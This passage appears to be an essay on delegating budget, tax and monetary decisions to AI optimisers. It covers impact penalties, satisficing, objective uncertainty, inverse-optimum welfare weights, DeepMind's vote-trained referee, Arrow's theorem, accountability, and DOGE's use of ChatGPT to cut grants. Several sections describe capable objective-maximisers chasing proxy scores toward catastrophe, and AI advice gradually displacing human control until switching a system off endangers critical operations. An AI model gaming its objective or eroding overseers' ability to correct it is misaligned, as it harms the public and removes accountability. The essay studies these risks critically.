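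A penalty for large changes is meant to protect things that nobody thought to list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged, then with a suitable objective any gain in its score is a real gain, but they acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the set of features is large and unknown. A cruder version penalises any departure from the current budget. Suppose the system's score is √a minus 0.1 times the square of the change in a. If a starts at 4, the system raises it to about 5.1, which is almost ideal. But if a starts at 8, the system raises it to about 8.8, and the true value falls from 4.24 to 4.05.

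The penalty also has to measure change from a fixed starting point. If the system compares each year's budget with the previous year's, it shifts spending by about one unit a year and, starting from 4, spends everything on the measured service by the seventh year. But a fixed starting point becomes outdated as the population ages or prices rise. A strong penalty would also slow the response to an emergency like the one in March 2020.

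### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that is good enough rather than searching for the best one. If the system stops as soon as its score reaches 2.3, it spends about 5.3 on the measured service and the true value is 4.47. If the ministry sets the threshold at 3, the system spends 9 and the true value drops to 4.00. The ministry therefore has to guess the score at which harm begins, without being able to measure that harm.

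A threshold also does not determine which acceptable option the system picks. Spending all 10 on the measured service passes a threshold of 2.3 too. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the policies that people would ordinarily suggest. The expected harm can then be at most ten times that of an ordinary suggestion. This guarantee is useful if ordinary suggestions are almost never disastrous, but the method excludes any policy that no official would have thought of.

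*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for limiting a system's capabilities. It calls a result catastrophic if it is much worse than what a system that knew nothing, and so achieved nothing, would have produced. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe, because a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still does some good. The paper also notes that most cases of score-chasing in earlier research were harmless. A ministry would have to find the right limit for itself, and might be tempted to raise it each time the results looked good.

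### Doubt about the objective

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes that a machine should treat its stated objective as evidence about what people want and remain unsure about the rest. Suppose a system must decide whether to merge some rural clinics. It estimates a 70% chance that the merger makes people better off by 10 and a 30% chance that it makes them worse off by 10. Going ahead is worth 4 on average. First asking an official who would stop the merger only if it were harmful is worth 7 on average, because the official would prevent the loss. The system therefore has a reason to ask, which it would not have if it were certain of its objective.

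The system's reason to ask the official depends on her judgement. If she also blocked half of the good mergers, asking would be worth only 3.5, and the system would do better to go ahead without her. The reason to ask also weakens as the system becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. And the system will only ask about outcomes included in the objectives it considers possible. If none of those objectives includes being able to walk to a clinic, it will not ask about that.

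Brunnermeier suggests the same approach for banks' AI, which would infer what regulators want from how they behave. But regulators make mistakes, and their behaviour, like a coefficient in the Taylor rule, reflects their beliefs about the economy as well as their goals.

### Scheduled revision

People can also correct an objective as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this by letting a person replace the objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch the machine off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in its score. They therefore assume that whatever the machine takes from omitted features goes into the included ones. If each new objective includes the features that matter most at the margin, and the machine moves slowly enough between replacements, every step is an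 improvement. If each objective also includes only the most and least valuable features at the margin, and the machine can hold all the others constant, the process leads to the best possible outcome.

In the two-service example, once the system is spending 8 on the measured service and 2 on the unmeasured one, an extra euro does twice as much good in the unmeasured service. The next objective should therefore reward that service, which requires somebody to inspect it and judge how it is doing. The review must also come before the damage is done. Cuts to nurse training may take ten years to affect patients, so a yearly review would find nothing wrong for most of that time. Frequent revision also makes a central bank's promise of 2% inflation less believable.

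The people authorised to revise the objective must remain able to do so in practice. The VoxEU column predicts that a central bank would come to rely on BoB after years of good results and neglect its other preparations, so that switching it off in a crisis might endanger critical systems. Brunnermeier shares this worry about AI trading and recommends keeping a separate market where people still trade, even though this is less efficient in normal times. For a finance ministry, the equivalent would be to keep employing officials who can draw up a budget without the system.

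## Deriving the objective from choices, surveys and votes

Whoever revises an objective still has to decide how much weight to give one person's gain compared with another's. Officials may prefer to get that weight from the public. Researchers have tried inferring it from existing taxes, asking for it in surveys, and having people vote on a policy's results without mentioning weights.

### Working backwards from existing taxes

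Economists normally start with welfare weights and calculate the best tax rates. The inverse-optimum method starts with the actual tax rates, assumes that the government chose them because they were the best available, and solves for the weights that would make this true. Rearranging Saez's formula gives

G = 1 − α × e × T′ / (1 − T′)

If the marginal rate at €100,000 is 50%, α is 2 and e is 0.25, then G is 0.5, so the government acts as if an extra euro for people above €100,000 were worth half as much as a euro for the average person. Repeating the calculation at a higher income gives the average weight on people above that income. Suppose 10% of people earn over €100,000 and have an average weight of 0.5, and 2% earn over €200,000 and have an average weight of 0.3. The 8% in between must then have an average weight of 0.55.

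The implied G depends heavily on e. For the same 50% rate, G is 0.76 if e is 0.12 and 0.2 if e is 0.40. If e is above 0.5, G is negative, which means the government counts a gain to high earners as a loss to society. The rate is then so high that lowering it would raise more revenue, so the government could make high earners better off and have money left over for everybody else.

In *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008) applied the method to France. Among single workers in a 1995 survey, marginal rates from income tax and benefits rose from 18% at the lowest wages to 36% at the highest. The implied weights were positive and fell with income, as most people would expect. But counting health insurance contributions as taxes added about 15 percentage points to the rates. With these higher rates, the weights on the top 5% are negative if a 1% rise in hourly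 take-home pay makes people work 0.5% more, but stay positive if the increase in work is below about 0.35%.

Bourguignon and Spadaro conclude that the French authorities either believed people respond weakly to taxes or gave the richest a negative weight. The first explanation is more plausible, since the French estimates of this response that they cite are only 0.1 to 0.2 for men, though about 0.5 for married women. The combined rate may also not have been chosen by anyone, because income tax and health contributions have different purposes and histories.

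*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) uses every United States income tax return from 2012. The weights fall from about 1.15 for the lowest earners to 0.65 for the highest, so a dollar counts about 1.77 times as much at the bottom as at the top.

That difference is very small. If the rich consume 20 times as much as the poor, it corresponds to an inequality aversion (η) of about 0.2. In 2023 the federal government's guidance on regulations allowed an η of 1.4, which would make a dollar for the poor count 66 times as much as a dollar for the rich. It is hard to believe that both numbers reflect what the American government values.

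Hendren also interprets each weight as the cost to the government of making someone at that income $1 better off, which doesn't depend on anybody's values. For a low earner, the cost is about $1.15, because some people change how much they earn in order to receive more. Making a high earner $1 worse off raises only about $0.65, because high earners respond by reporting less income. Making a low earner $1 better off through the tax system therefore costs high earners about $1.77.

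An automated system could use this figure to judge projects. If a project is worth $1 million to the poor and costs the rich $1.5 million, it helps the poor at a lower cost than taxes can. If it costs the rich $2 million, the government would do better to drop the project and make the tax system more progressive. Dropping the project is only better for the poor if the government actually changes the taxes.

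### Whether taxes express values

The Netherlands is a good place to test the method's premise because the major parties submit detailed tax and benefit plans to the planning bureau that Tinbergen once directed. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by each party's plans. Every party gave people on middle incomes a higher weight than the poor and gave the rich a weight close to zero. In an earlier draft, *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), the weight on the rich was slightly negative because the parties' top tax rates were above the level that raises the most revenue.

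No utilitarian or prioritarian who thinks that money matters more to the poor would choose these weights. Someone might defend them on grounds of desert, for example by arguing that people who could work but don't should count for less. Jacobs and colleagues instead explain them by political incentives. If they are right, the weights measure how much political influence each group has.

In the earlier choice between €1 billion in tax cuts for middle earners and clinics worth €800 million to poor residents, a system that used the Dutch weights would choose the tax cuts. It would choose the clinics only if a euro for the poor counted more than 1.25 times as much as a euro for middle earners, and the Dutch ratio is lower than that.

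The parties' weights also hardly differed from those implied by the existing tax system. If tax plans expressed values, parties that disagree about redistribution should have had clearly different weights. The more likely explanation seems to be that each party started from existing taxes and proposed modest changes, though the parties may agree more than they admit.

Lobbying is a further problem. American fund managers pay a reduced tax rate on much of their share of investors' profits. If the method separated people by occupation, this reduced rate would count as evidence of special concern for fund managers' welfare.

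Even if existing taxes reflected the public's values, an optimiser that used weights inferred from them could not improve the tax system, because those weights are the ones that make current taxes look optimal. It could only use them for other decisions, such as those about clinics and roads. Like the coefficients in the Taylor rule, the weights also mix policymakers' goals with their beliefs about the economy.

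### Asking people what they would trade

In 2014 Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot tried to measure how much different aspects of well-being matter to people. They listed 136 aspects, from health to having a sense of purpose, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options. One option might offer slightly better health and the other slightly more financial security. If people are evenly split between one extra point of health and two extra points of security, health gets twice the weight.

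Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights, but so did family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values. When choosing between national policies, respondents also cared a lot about political rights and compassion for people who struggle. Like the 2012 survey by three of the same economists, these results are evidence against using life satisfaction as the only objective. Such answers could also supply weights for a dashboard with 31 indicators.

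The weights describe the trade-offs a typical person would make within her own life or for the country as a whole. They don't show whether a point of health for Anna is worth more than a point for Boris, so the ministry would still need a social welfare function. The choices were also hypothetical, and answers about such choices depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked respondents to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they said that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it.

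Thomas Schelling, an American economist, found a similar problem with taxes. He asked his students whether rich families should get a larger tax reduction for having a child than poor families, and they said no. He then asked them to suppose that the law treated families with children as the standard case and charged childless couples a surcharge. They also said no when he asked whether poor couples should pay as large a surcharge as rich ones. No tax schedule can satisfy both answers, because the reduction for having a child is the same amount of money as the surcharge for not having one. If childless couples pay €2,000 extra when they are rich and €500 when they are poor, then a child saves the rich family €2,000 and the poor family €500.

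Edward McCaffery and Jonathan Baron later found in experiments that people favour more progressive taxes when a survey states them in percentages rather than dollars. An official who chooses the wording could therefore change the welfare weights without appearing to do so.

People also adjust poorly for quantity when they value things. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to prevent birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The implied value of one bird is about 90 times as high at 2,000 birds as at 200,000, and an optimiser's objective would have to specify which value to use.

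Researchers can show people that their answers conflict and ask them to reconsider. This probably gives better answers than a single quick survey, but it takes time, and people may resolve the same conflict in different ways.

### Training a mechanism on votes

Another approach is to let people experience two policies and vote for the one they prefer. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this at the AI company DeepMind with a four-player investment game, described in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

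In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins, depending on the group. Players can keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A referee then divides the fund among the players. If the referee always divides it equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so a player earns the most by keeping every coin and taking a share of what the others contribute.

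The researchers compared their AI referee with three rules based on political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, while the libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, on the view that they are responsible for their choices but not for their starting position. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and three poor players contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rules divide it like this:

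| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Training the AI referee on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how several thousand earlier participants had played. Earlier players had mostly voted for the referee that paid them more relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted the same way. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the AI referee to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other simple rules in a simulated tournament.

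Finally, new groups played under the AI referee and a rival referee, then voted on which to play under again for money. They did not know that one referee was an AI.

| Rival | Votes for the AI |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| AI trained on perfectly self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

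The human referees had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote, so they had good reason to try. The AI's narrow lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came mostly from games in which all four players started with 10 coins, where it won 64.5% of the vote. When players started with unequal amounts, it won about 51%, based on the counts in Koster and colleagues' preprint. The AI's way of sharing between rich and poor was therefore about as popular as the liberal egalitarian rule, which came from existing philosophy.

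The AI's policy was close to that idea. It paid players roughly according to the share of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds, which makes the policy simple enough to describe in a sentence, an advantage over the AI Economist's tax schedules.

Koster and colleagues say that their method spares researchers from choosing an objective for each problem. This is partly true, but their formula for votes contains welfare weights. An extra coin raises the relative payout by 0.5 for a player who started with 2 coins and by 0.1 for one who started with 10, so if both are undecided, giving the coin to the poorer player wins five times as many expected votes. The formula also gives more weight to undecided voters. A coin for someone with an even chance of voting for the AI adds about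 five times as many expected votes as a coin for someone who is 95% certain to. The weights based on starting coins at least come from how people voted, but few philosophers would give someone less because they had already decided how to vote.

### What happens to minorities

A system that maximises votes gains little by helping people whose votes it doesn't need. The AI trained on perfectly self-interested players paid the three poorer players to win their votes and neglected the rich one. This strategy failed because the rich player could shrink the fund by withholding contributions. That player soon stopped contributing, and the group as a whole earned less.

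Other minorities have no such power. Suppose a health service spends €250 million a year on dialysis for 5,000 patients. Ending the treatment would pay for a rebate of €5 to each of 50 million adults. Most voters would probably be horrified, but the formula in the experiment predicts each person's vote from that person's own payout, so a system trained with it would predict that the rebate wins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protections to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. Somebody would have to write those protections and decide how much they may cost.

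The researchers also chose the rivals, and a referee can win a vote only against the alternatives on offer. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by an overlapping team, describes a later version of the method that doesn't rely on rivals chosen by researchers. It begins with a random way of dividing the fund, lets people play two rounds of games under it and vote, and trains a new referee to win more votes than the last. After about seven repetitions, the resulting referee was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

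But the review warns that people who know their votes will train a system may vote strategically to influence it. This hardly matters in a game played for a few pounds, but a trade association that expected its members' answers to set next year's taxes would surely advise them how to answer. Tacchetti and colleagues also point out that researchers still choose whom to ask and how to combine the votes, and that the voting leaves out public debate. They describe the research as mostly at the proof-of-concept stage.

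### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting between two policies always produces a winner or a tie, but with three or more it may not produce a best policy. Suppose three equally large groups vote on how to return some tax revenue, and everyone votes for the plan that gives them more.

| Yearly income | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €600 | €0 | €300 |
| €30,000 | €300 | €600 | €0 |
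| €100,000 | €0 | €300 | €600 |

B beats A, because the middle and rich groups both get more. C beats B with the votes of the poor and the rich, and A beats C with the votes of the poor and the middle. An optimiser that replaced the current plan whenever another would win a majority would never stop switching. If parliament held only two votes, whoever chose the order could decide the result, because starting with A against B leads to C and starting with B against C leads to A.

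Voting cycles don't always occur. If people are voting only on a single tax rate, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every other rate. Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their simulated tournament, but the tournament covered only a limited family of rules. Cycles are a standard problem when people vote on how to divide a sum of money, which is a large part of budgeting.

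Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. He considered any method that turns individuals' rankings of the options into a ranking for society, and asked for five things:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
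- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's.

No method satisfies all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people (at least two). Majority voting fails the second condition. The Borda count, another common method, avoids cycles by giving each option points for its position in every person's ranking, but it fails the fourth condition.

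Suppose an option gets 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then move C to last place, A moves up to second in their rankings and wins by 8 points to 7, even though no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

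If an automated system drafts the options as well as counting the votes, it could change which of the serious plans wins by adding a plan that hardly anybody wants.

### Sen's way out

Arrow's method uses only rankings, so it cannot reflect that Plan B costs the poor group €600 compared with Plan A, or 6% of their income, while it gives the rich group €300, or 0.3% of theirs. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help unless those strengths can be compared between people. If they can, several reasonable methods, including the utilitarian sum, satisfy conditions like Arrow's.

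If η is 1 and the middle group's weight is 1, a euro has a weight of 3 for the poor group and 0.3 for the rich group. Per person in each group, Plan A then scores 2,100, Plan C scores 1,080 and Plan B scores 690. This removes the cycle, and adding a fourth plan would not change these scores. However, somebody has to choose η, and voting was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

Sen thought rough comparisons are often enough. In this example, Plan A scores highest for anyone who thinks a euro matters more to a poorer person than to a richer one, however large they think the difference is. These people could still disagree about whether B or C comes second, but that would matter only if A were unavailable.

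## Who may set the objective and who answers for the result

Surveys and votes don't settle all the weights, so somebody with public authority has to choose the rest. Democracies already delegate some economic decisions to unelected people, and their reasons for delegating interest rates but not taxes are also relevant to delegating decisions to software.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

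*How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A central bank with goal independence decides what to aim for, including how much output matters compared with inflation, while one with instrument independence decides how to reach its goals. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government fixed its goals. A bank required to increase the money supply by a set percentage, as Friedman wanted, would have neither.

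Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have a clear mandate, a free choice of means and a duty to account for the results. They argued that lowering inflation reduces output even when everyone trusts the central bank. Germany's Bundesbank was famous for its independence, yet by their estimates Germany lost 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point by which inflation fell between 1981 and 1986. The United States lost 1.8% per point in the early 1980s. They did not think a bank isolated from politics should choose λ, the weight on output, which determines how much output to give up for lower inflation. Mishkin (2018), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, also argues that a central bank in a democracy should not set its own goals if this can be avoided.

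The inflation target and λ in an interest-rate setter's loss function are goals, and the interest rate is the instrument. A legislature would have to set both numbers to give an optimiser only instrument independence. The US Congress has set neither, and the Fed chose its 2% target itself. If Congress adopted Mallaby's algorithmic Fed without choosing λ, a programmer would have to choose it, and would then have the goal independence that Debelle and Fischer did not want central bankers to have.

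### Why parliaments keep the budget

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* quotes Alan Blinder's observation that many democracies have independent central banks but all leave taxes to elected officials. The difficulty of keeping promises does not explain the difference. A government that promises low taxes on new factories has a reason to raise them once the factories are built, just as a central bank has a reason to create surprise inflation.

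Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed seven conditions for handing a policy to an independent agency. He had human officials in mind. The table applies his conditions to software, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Condition | Software that sets interest rates | Software that sets taxes and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, if they agree on λ | No settled measure of well-being exists |
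| Public preferences are stable | Mostly | They change with elections |
| Politicians would struggle to keep their promises | Yes | Sometimes, as with public debt |
| The instruments work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | Depends on the programme |
| No big choices about distribution or values | Mostly | These choices are much of the job |
| Legislators can monitor the results | Yes | Hard when effects take decades |
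| The wish for public esteem binds the policymaker to the goal | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Tucker's last condition matters because officials might otherwise abandon an unpopular goal. A program doesn't need a motive to keep to its goal, but the people who maintain it do, because they could change the objective.

Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, considers superior expertise necessary but not sufficient for delegating a decision, because experts can give public advice and leave the decision to a politician. The same applies to AI. A system that forecasts inflation better than any economist is worth consulting, but letting it set the interest rate requires further justification.

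Some of Tucker's rules for designing an agency fit software badly. He wants several equal members to deliberate and vote, partly because their disagreements inform public debate. He also wants multiple goals ranked in strict order. A human committee can interpret such a ranking sensibly, but an optimiser that put inflation strictly first would ignore lost output altogether. He wants an agency to consult elected representatives before it uses its legal powers in a way nobody had foreseen. An optimiser searches for such uses, so it would need some way to recognise them.

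### What officials and politicians work for

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, use incentives to explain the division of labour between politicians and officials. In their model, a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's ability and effort, and voters see only the total. A politician wants the result to be just good enough for re-election, while an official wants to look as able as possible to future employers and professional peers.

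When ability varies a lot, as it does in technical work, a politician's effort has less influence on whether they are re-elected. If the spread of ability doubles, an extra unit of effort adds only half as much to the chance of re-election. An official's incentive does not weaken in this way, so technical tasks suit officials better.

The model's result is less clear for redistribution. Suppose a policymaker has €12,000 to divide among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives two of the voters €6,000 each and the third nothing. An official instructed to be fair gives each €4,000. People who did not know which voter they would be would choose the fair official, particularly if they disliked risk. But an official without clear instructions might give everything to one person, and then the politician could be the safer choice. In either case, politicians prefer to control redistribution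 themselves because it helps them build winning coalitions.

India delegates some redistribution to an independent Finance Commission, which shares out revenue among the states by criteria such as poverty. A Planning Commission that included politicians did a similar job. Alesina and Tabellini cite Stuti Khemani's finding that the independent commission's transfers were more consistent with stated equity aims than the Planning Commission's.

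An algorithm has no career to advance or election to win, so these incentives do not apply to it. It is closer to an agent with an explicit performance contract. Alesina and Tabellini say that delegation would always be better than leaving policy to politicians if society could write such contracts without restriction. They set this possibility aside because many public goals are hard to measure. Automation doesn't make them easier to measure. A fair division of €12,000 among three identical voters is simple to specify, but a fair national budget requires a social welfare function. A system trained to win votes would also behave like the politician in the model.

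### The democratic objection

Many people would object to an automated budget even if it worked well. Their argument has three premises:

- A policy that moves resources from some citizens to others needs a public justification.
- Justifying a policy requires someone who can give reasons for it and whom citizens can remove.
- An automated system cannot give reasons, and citizens cannot remove it.

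It follows that an automated system should not set such policies.

Interest rates also move resources between citizens, for example from people who lose their jobs to people with savings, yet democracies let central banks set them. A defender of the objection can say that redistribution is a side effect of interest rates but often the purpose of taxes. This is a difference of degree, and central banks have blurred it since 2008 by buying huge amounts of bonds. A better reply to the objection may be that legislators can justify an automatic policy once, when they adopt it. Few people demand a new justification each time a formula raises pensions in line with prices. But the legislators who chose that formula could see what it would do, whereas nobody could explain the AI Economist's tax schedules even afterwards.

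Citizens cannot vote out an algorithm, but they cannot vote out central bankers either. Tucker treats this as a problem to solve rather than a precedent. Voters who are angry at a government can replace it and keep their faith in the system, but failures by people they cannot vote out gradually erode that faith. Tucker adds in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that courts cannot make up for this, although legal limits on an agency are necessary. He wants elected legislators to set the agency's objective and monitor its performance. This could also work for an algorithm. Voters who dislike the result know whom to remove if parliament voted for the objective, but not if a contractor picked the weights.

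The claim that a system cannot be removed or give reasons is the easiest premise to challenge. A legislature could switch off a program more easily than it could dismiss a central bank governor whose job is protected by law. A published objective may also be easier to inspect than a committee's motives. If Friedman's account of Nixon and Arthur Burns is right, nobody could have learned from the Fed's public statements how much the coming election mattered to its decisions. Anyone could look up the weight a published objective puts on output, and an opposition party could campaign to change it.

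Still, an objective explains only part of a decision, because the rate also depends on the system's model of the economy. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a regulator's AI may be unable to explain a decision in terms that a bank, a judge or the regulator itself could understand, which makes the decision hard for the bank to challenge. A language model can write fluent reasons for a decision, but these, like a committee's reasons, may not describe what produced it.

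The objection is more convincing if giving reasons includes listening to the reply. Suppose villagers tell a minister that closing their clinic will cut them off from care whenever snow blocks the road. She can decide that winter access matters, even though nobody had listed it beforehand. If an optimiser's fixed objective omits winter access, the villagers' point cannot affect the result unless a person revises the objective. The objection therefore allows automated calculation, but it rules out a budget system whose objective no elected person has adopted, or whose decisions cannot be appealed to a person with the power to change them.

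### Agreement without agreed reasons

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements". People with different fundamental values often agree on a particular decision and leave their reasons unstated. They may also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "maximum employment", while disagreeing about what it requires.

Budgets depend on such agreements. In the earlier example of a dashboard with two indicators, budget B was best for anyone who valued an extra year of healthy life at between €1,000 and €3,000 of yearly income per person. A party that values it at €1,200 and a party that values it at €2,800 can pass B together without discussing the figure. If an optimiser set the budget, they would have to agree on a single figure first. B is best under either party's figure this year, but next year the ministry might consider a programme that costs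 €2,000 for each extra year of healthy life, and the two figures would then lead to opposite decisions. The parties would have to settle now a dispute that may never arise, and B might fail as a result.

Stating exact weights can also offend people. Few politicians would vote for a law saying that a gain to the rich counts for almost nothing, although the Dutch parties' tax plans imply that it does. Advocates of exact objectives answer that the weights exist whether or not they are stated, and that voters are entitled to see them.

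Tucker provides some evidence for the advocates' side. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has to protect investors, keep markets fair and orderly, and help companies raise capital, but no law specifies how to weigh these goals against each other. He reported in 2018 that its new chair, a Trump appointee, planned to put more emphasis on raising capital. Because the mandate was vague, the president could in effect change the objective by choosing the chair, without a change in the law. A precise objective would have made this harder.

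Whether vagueness does harm depends largely on who settles the disputes it postpones. Legislators who pass a budget for different reasons argue about the next one themselves a year later. If they give a vague mandate to an agency or a software team, somebody else decides for them. It is therefore reasonable to accept vagueness in a parliament's own bargains but demand precision in its instructions to a machine.

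A ministry could preserve some room for compromise by giving the system a range instead of a single number. With a range of €1,200 to €2,800, the system would choose B on its own but refer the €2,000 programme to parliament. This becomes less practical as the number of weights grows, because hardly any choice would be best across every range, so most decisions would go back to parliament.

### From advice to decision

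Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, cites the European Central Bank's position that humans must remain firmly in control, and asks what they would control. Even if AI only advises and people decide, a committee may keep all its formal authority while software increasingly determines which risks and scenarios it considers. For example, if the software never presents a scenario in which inflation falls by itself, members may raise rates without anyone having argued against that scenario.

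Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a purely advisory role will not last. Officials who come to depend on a system may have no other source of advice, and the system then in effect makes the decision. Career incentives could speed this up, because an official who wrongly overrides a system with a good record will have to explain herself, while one who follows its bad advice can blame the system.

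The ECB's own experience is more reassuring so far. When its machine-learning model forecast higher inflation than the official projection in 2025, staff evidently did not defer to it, although they would have done better to give it more weight. Mustacchi argues about where a gradual change could lead, and she does not describe a central bank that has already lost control.

She proposes that accountability should cover the analysis as well as the vote. Whenever AI plays a material part, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. The bank would not have to publish every model. Such a record would make it harder to blame the software. The record alone would not give reviewers the skill or time to find mistakes, so a bank could keep complete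 records and still have people approve outputs they did not understand.

### AI in the DOGE spending cuts

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 to cut federal spending, used AI tools in at least two agencies. Both tools used language models to sort spending into what to keep and what officials might cancel, and neither was an optimiser.

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to label contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. ProPublica found that the language model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and that the instructions did not define key terms such as "core medical/benefits". GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts and sometimes greatly overstated their value. The VA had cancelled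 about 600 contracts in all by then. One of the flagged contracts that the VA later cancelled was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device, according to ProPublica.

Lavingia told ProPublica that people reviewed every contract before it was cancelled, and the gap between 2,000 and 600 suggests that they did not simply follow the list. But many VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions, which Mustacchi's record is meant to prevent. ProPublica also quotes Lavingia as saying, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". Not all the haste was due to AI. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a republished ProPublica article, describes an email from before Lavingia's analysis that gave staff at most 255 characters to respond.

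The second case led to a detailed court record. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, selected them. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. For grants the staff had marked as not applicable, Fox pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters total.

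Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a project to recover ancient Jewish texts with special imaging. The question did not cover a project's scholarly value, and the words "at all" set the threshold for a yes about as low as possible.

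A better prompt would probably not have saved many grants. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, and the NEH's acting chairman testified that the aim was a clean slate. ChatGPT seems to have mattered more for producing a reason for each cut than for choosing which grants to cut. The case is good evidence that officials can use AI to justify choices they want to make anyway, but we can learn little from it about how well AI would choose between budgets.

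The criterion also conflicted with the law. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the diversity of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. Fox's earlier keyword search had flagged grants for words such as "tribal" and "immigrants". McMahon, a federal judge in New York, found no sign that either man had read the statute. The law also requires the NEH's chair to consider the advice of a council of 26 private citizens before approving or rejecting most applications, so Congress had specified both the purpose of the grants and who should judge them.

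In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, the political scientist Henry Farrell argues that DOGE's supporters wanted a bureaucracy that answers mainly to the people at the top, and saw AI as a way around officials who resist. He says other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public. A supporter of DOGE could fairly object that voters elected the president and not the officials who obstruct him, but voters also elect Congress, which wrote the NEH's objective and approved its money.

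In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Government lawyers had argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". Her ruling leaves responsibility with the people who chose the tool and wrote the question. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that politicians like to delegate risky tasks partly because they can then blame the agency, and they could blame software in the same way.

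A separate case in Oregon concerned NEH money for state humanities councils. OPB's *Federal judge sides with Oregon and federal councils* (2025) reports that Judge Michael Simon found the councils likely to win their claim that withholding the money was unconstitutional, because Congress, not the president, holds the power of the purse. On that reasoning, the cuts would have been unlawful even if the AI had made no mistakes.
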